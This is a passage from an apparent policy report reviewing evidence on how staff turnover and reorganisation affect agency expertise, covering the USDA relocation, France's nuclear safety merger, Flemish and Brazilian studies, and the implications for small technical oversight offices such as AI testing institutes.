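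## Studies of what turnover and reorganisation do to agencies

Other things are usually happening to an office while it reorganises. The State Department was sending diplomats to Iraq and Afghanistan when it merged its arms control bureaus, and many of the nuclear weapons agency's staff were nearing retirement when the 2025 cuts began. To work out how much damage the reorganisation itself caused, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar offices that were not reorganised or the same office in an ordinary year. Most of the comparisons researchers have found involve economists, grant managers, Flemish agencies and Brazilian schools rather than offices that oversee weapons or reactors.

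### The move to Kansas City

In August 2018 the US agriculture secretary announced that he would move most of two research agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mainly economists, who study subjects such as food safety and farm trade. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants. In June 2019 the secretary chose Kansas City, and staff had about four months to decide whether to go.

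The department planned to move posts, not abolish them, so the case shows what happens when an agency loses people but can replace them. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) compared staffing records, publications and grant dates from before and after the move. In fiscal 2019 about 121 permanent employees left ERS and 157 left NIFA, or 44% and 55% of the staff at the start of the year. The average for federal employees is 6.2% a year, according to Vanderbilt University (2017).

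| | September 2018 | During the disruption | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS permanent staff | 273 | About 150 (July 2020) | 246 |
| NIFA permanent staff | 288 | About 150 (July 2020) | 246 |
| ERS economists | 165 | 131 (September 2019) | 168 |
| ERS staff with over two years at the agency | 84% | – | 34% |
| NIFA staff with over two years at the agency | 82% | – | 21% |

The Economic Research Service (ERS) published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020, but by 2021 it was producing about as many reports as before its move from Washington to Kansas City. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which moved at the same time, took a median of 235 days to fund competitive grants proposed in fiscal 2019, 30 days longer than the year before. It also lost seven of its eight budget staff, and payments to universities under another grant programme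 started about two months late.

GAO had no comparison group of agencies that stayed in Washington. The pandemic could explain some of the fall in ERS's publications in 2020, but it can't explain much of NIFA's late payments. By 31 March 2020, only weeks into the pandemic, no university had received that year's money, whereas in earlier years payments had begun on at least a third of the grants by then. The departures were also far too numerous and sudden for retirement or ordinary job changes to explain.

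Experience recovered much more slowly than output. Based on the percentages in the table, the number of people with more than two years at their agency fell from about 229 to 84 at ERS and from about 236 to 52 at NIFA. Managers can restore headcount as fast as they can hire, but new employees need more than two years to reach that level of experience.

Output could recover sooner partly because a new economist arrives with a doctorate and can write a report in the first year. Managers also protected the most urgent work. ERS kept up its outlook reports, which the law requires, but did less other research. NIFA borrowed five budget staff from another agency, and the department brought in contractors and retired employees.

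Counting reports and days is also a poor way to measure quality. A new grant officer can follow the written procedure on time and still fund a weaker project because a colleague who remembered a similar failure has left. GAO did not assess whether the reports or grant decisions had changed in quality. It also counted only service at the agency as experience, so a recruit with 20 years at a university counts as new. The figures therefore exaggerate the loss of general skill, but they are a reasonable guide to the loss of institutional memory.

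The department expected the move to save nearly $300 million over 15 years, Agri-Pulse reported. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that this estimate left out the potential costs of attrition and disruption. The department had predicted in briefing papers that 65% to 75% of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area.

Roy Blunt, then a senator for Missouri, argued that Kansas City's resources more than made up for a short-term loss of people who were "well along in their career anyway". Tom Bewick, a NIFA programme leader who agreed to move there, said that the remaining staff were doing two or three people's work (Illinois Public Media's *Critics Of Relocating USDA Research Agencies Point To Brain Drain*). GAO's later figures on headcount support Blunt's view, while its figures on experience support Bewick's.

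### France's nuclear safety merger

France merged two nuclear safety bodies on 1 January 2025. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) had regulated civil nuclear sites, while the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave technical advice. The new authority, ASNR, has ASN's duties and almost all of IRSN's (ASNR, 2026).

According to a committee record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the combined workforce consists of 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN civil servants. The record describes the law behind the merger as more a way to prevent accidents than an administrative and budgetary exercise. The service that supplies the badges that measure workers' radiation doses went to the French atomic energy commission.

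The law's title also refers to the revival of the nuclear industry, so the government evidently expected the regulator to have more work. In ASN's report for 2024, the director general argued that every decision, inspection and permit would now draw on up-to-date expertise informed by the authority's own research. This is a reasonable hope, because an inspector who works beside a specialist in metal fatigue can ask a question the same day instead of commissioning a formal opinion.

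The case against the merger is about independence. The trade union CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argues that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment behind it. If an expert inside the authority thinks a reactor needs costly repairs, managers under pressure to approve it might ask for a milder opinion. Senator Lugar had a similar worry about putting American treaty negotiators and verifiers in one bureau. According to its summary of its 2025 report, ASNR has since defined how it will publish expert opinions. This could answer part of the objection if ASNR publishes opinions that its managers overrule.

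Apparently no one has published a count of the specialists who left because of the merger. According to OPECST, parliament's science and technology office, ASNR had to give it two reports by 1 July 2025, one on the resources ASNR would need and one on how the reform had gone. Yearly resignations from the former IRSN teams, before and after the merger, would be the most useful figure to publish.

Even a clear rise in resignations would be hard to interpret, because the authority started work while France had no budget for 2025, as OPECST noted at another hearing. The authority spent much of its first year on practical matters. In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, Gupta (2026) writes that it defined roles on 2 January and began to integrate teams while keeping its services running. It also set up a single emergency centre and a joint body for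 staff representatives, and began to connect two computer systems. Colleagues doing similar work may have different terms of employment, because IRSN's staff were salaried employees and ASN's were civil servants.

### Agencies that reorganise again and again

Governments often reorganise an agency before it has recovered from the last change. In *More reforms, less innovation?*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017) tested whether this does cumulative harm. They studied 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, using a database of structural changes since 1980 and a 2013 survey of the bodies' top managers.

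They gave each reform a strength of 3 (for example, absorbing part of another organisation), 2 (a new legal status) or 1 (a new name). They divided the strength by the number of years between the reform and the survey, squared the result and added up the squares for each body. A reform of strength 3 counts for 9 if it happened one year before the survey and 1 if it happened three years before. They then divided each body's total by the average across all the bodies.

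The managers rated how well innovation, risk-taking, experimentation and creativity described their organisations, which gave a culture score between 0 and 1. Each extra point on the reform index was associated with a culture score about 0.014 lower. An organisation one standard deviation (2.85 points) higher on the reform index than another would score about 0.04 lower on culture, a little under a third of a standard deviation.

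This effect is modest, and the evidence for it is fairly thin because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The reform index averages 1.1 but reaches 16.3, so a few heavily reformed bodies may account for much of the result. The survey also covered only one point in time, and ministers may reorganise bodies because they are not innovative. Wynen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that many of the reforms had other causes, such as new fashions in public management.

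Their follow-up, *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019), measured absence from work, which doesn't depend on a manager's opinion, at 34 Flemish public bodies between 2012 and 2016. Absence rose disproportionately after intense sequences of reform, but the researchers' own summary, *Repetitive reform* (Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues), doesn't include the size of the increase. Absence is also an indirect measure, because a stressed specialist who comes to work every day may still be doing worse reviews.

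The researchers explain these results with threat rigidity, the theory that when people feel threatened, managers make more decisions themselves and staff fall back on familiar routines and avoid risks. The 2017 study did not measure centralisation, so this explanation is plausible but unproven for its results.

Related research on Norwegian government bodies is more directly relevant to safety. Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues (2021), in *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties*, report that repeated reforms made staff more likely to keep quiet about controversial problems. Even an expert reviewer is of little use if they notice a weak test but don't mention it, and attrition figures would not show this kind of harm.

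### Changes of government in Washington and Brazil

Elections give researchers a better comparison than most reorganisations do, because elections happen on a fixed schedule and affect many agencies at once. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out political appointees and estimated how each career employee's chance of leaving changed in a president's first year, allowing for factors such as age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

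In an average year, 8.0% of senior career executives left. In a president's first year, that rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, which amounted to about 110 extra departures. The rate for supervisors rose by only 0.2 points, and the rate for the workforce as a whole hardly changed. Specialists in the top three General Schedule grades showed no similar increase. Over this period, elections drove out some senior managers but few of the people who did the technical work.

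The effect was larger in agencies whose outlook clashed with the president's. In an early version of the study, described by Vanderbilt University, senior turnover after an election was 10.2% in those agencies and 8.6% overall. Bolton and colleagues estimate that elections, policy priorities and ideological differences together could raise senior turnover by 30.9% in some agencies during a president's first three years, which would lift an annual rate of 8% to about 10.5%. The published version, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), gives a similar figure of nearly one-third.

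The records cover almost every civilian agency but leave out the Defense Department and people in sensitive jobs, so they miss many of the specialists most relevant here. They also don't show what expertise the people who left had. Recent politics may be unusual too, so an average from 1988 to 2011 could well understate the effect of a change of government today. Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 934 departures in the first 18 months of President Trump's second term, more than twice as many as under Obama or Biden, though these were political appointees rather than career specialists.

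*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) also measured what happened to a public service. It compared Brazilian municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with those where a new party narrowly lost. Luck decides many very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, which makes this the most convincing of these studies on cause and effect.

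New mayors replaced both managers and ordinary staff across several services. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, reports that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. The total number of employees also rose, so staff cuts cannot explain what followed.

In schools run by the municipality, test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools outside the municipality's control showed no such effect, so general upheaval in the town probably does not explain the lower scores. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

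The study cannot fully separate the loss of experienced staff from the other things a new party does, such as choosing recruits for their loyalty or changing how schools work. Its results also come from places with close elections, which may differ from places where one party always wins.

### Why officials invest in expertise

Even an office that keeps all its staff can lose expertise if they stop learning. In 2007 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty published a model of when officials choose to become experts. Much of an official's knowledge, such as why an agency rejected a design ten years ago, is worth little to other employers. Officials therefore have little reason to acquire it for pay alone, but they may do so if they have a say over policy.

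A simplified version shows how this works. The result of a policy depends partly on something unknown, such as how often a component fails, and σ² measures how uncertain it is. An official can learn the answer at a personal cost *c*. An expert with authority can then adjust the policy to fit, which removes a loss of σ². If *b* is how much the official cares about the result, and *q* is the chance of still having authority when the decision comes, learning is worthwhile when

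*q* × *b* × σ² > *c*.

If *b* × σ² is 10 and the cost of learning is 6, an official who is 90% sure of keeping some influence will learn, because the expected benefit is 9. At 50%, the expected benefit is 5, so the official won't learn. An official who doesn't care about the policy (*b* = 0) won't learn even in a completely secure job.

On this view, job protection and some freedom to make decisions encourage officials to develop expertise. But the officials most willing to learn are those with strong opinions about policy, so legislators who want experts have to accept that some decisions will favour the experts' own preferences. This is also an argument for occasional turnover, since a group of secure and committed officials could gradually move policy far from what voters want.

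The model also predicts damage before anyone resigns. An announcement that an office may close lowers *q* immediately, and staff may stop learning things that matter only there. This fits the finding that senior American executives, who had the most influence to lose, responded most to elections. *Repetitive reform* also fits, since it found that managers of frequently reformed Flemish bodies felt they had less autonomy. But this research did not measure how much officials chose to learn, so the model's central claim still needs a direct test.

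Its assumption about outside employers matters a good deal for AI. Companies highly value skill in attacking a model's safeguards, so a tester has a reason to develop it even in an insecure job, but much less reason to learn how the office's older tests work or why it dropped one. Job insecurity would therefore damage an AI institute's knowledge of its past work more than its supply of people who understand current models.

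### How turnover can help

Some departures improve an office. Newcomers may know methods that long-serving staff never learned, which matters most where the technology changes quickly, and they may question procedures that others follow out of habit. In slides for a 2018 talk, Akhtari and colleagues listed an end to entrenchment as a possible benefit of political turnover and the loss of organisation-specific skills as a drawback. The net effect in Brazilian schools was negative, but it could differ in an office that had become complacent.

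Turnover can also weaken an industry's influence over its regulator. A reviewer who has dealt with the same company for 20 years may be reluctant to accuse old acquaintances of a mistake, and a replacement has fewer such loyalties. But this benefit could disappear if the replacement hopes to join the company later, so the effect depends on where staff go when they leave as well as on how many leave.

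There is some evidence that the move to Kansas City had benefits. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) processed competitive grants proposed in fiscal 2020 faster than in any of the previous five years. Staff engagement and satisfaction scores fell sharply in 2019, but by 2021 they were higher than before the move, at 79 compared with 67 for the Economic Research Service and 70 compared with 45 for NIFA.

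Some of that improvement probably reflects a change in who answered. Many of the people who most disliked the change had left, and their replacements had applied knowing where the job was. Remote work may have helped too. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and officials thought this had widened the pool of candidates, but the agency could have offered remote work without losing half its staff. NIFA officials also said that changes in regulations and procedures affect how long grants take, so the faster processing doesn't show that new staff were better at the job.

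Wynen and colleagues accept that a single reform may do good, and Verlinden and colleagues say they are not arguing against change. They advise leaving time for recovery between reforms. Bolton and colleagues found tentative signs that vacancies at the top after an election encourage less senior executives to stay in the hope of promotion, which would offset part of the loss.

These are real benefits, but none of the studies shows that losing specialists made an office better at finding faults in dangerous technology. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving new and long-serving reviewers the same application, with several known errors, and comparing what they find. If the two groups caught different errors, the agency would have a good reason to put both newcomers and veterans on each review.

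### Applying the results to a few dozen specialists

The American election estimates are averages over thousands of people, and the effect they describe is small in a very small office. In an office with ten senior executives, an extra 1.6% leaving would mean one additional departure for every six or so new presidents. Chance will usually matter more. Suppose 30 specialists each have an 8% chance of leaving in a year, independently of one another. The office would lose five or more of them in about one year in 11 by chance alone. One year's departures from a small institute therefore aren't enough to show whether a reorganisation did harm. It is more useful to ask who left, what only they could do and why they went.

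The Flemish results come from bodies closer in size to a technical oversight office. A typical one had about 230 full-time posts and the smallest had 18, and size made no clear difference to the culture score. Repeated reform seems likely to affect staff who have to speak up in a technical office too, although the size of the effect there is unknown.

The size of the Brazilian effect probably doesn't apply to technical oversight, since teaching children has little in common with reviewing a reactor. The contrast between the two kinds of school is more useful. The new mayor did not control the staff at the schools that escaped harm, which suggests that a rule protecting technical posts from political replacement could help an office more than a law that only keeps it open.

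NIFA's budget team may be the closest comparison for a small testing or licensing unit. It lost seven of its eight people, then hired four replacements within about four months and three more by March 2020. By the end of May, nearly all the year's grants were in process. But the new staff had a written procedure, colleagues on loan from a sister agency and a payment process that repeats every year. An AI testing team or a group of reactor reviewers that lost seven of eight people would have far fewer qualified colleagues to borrow, and might go several years between similar problems.
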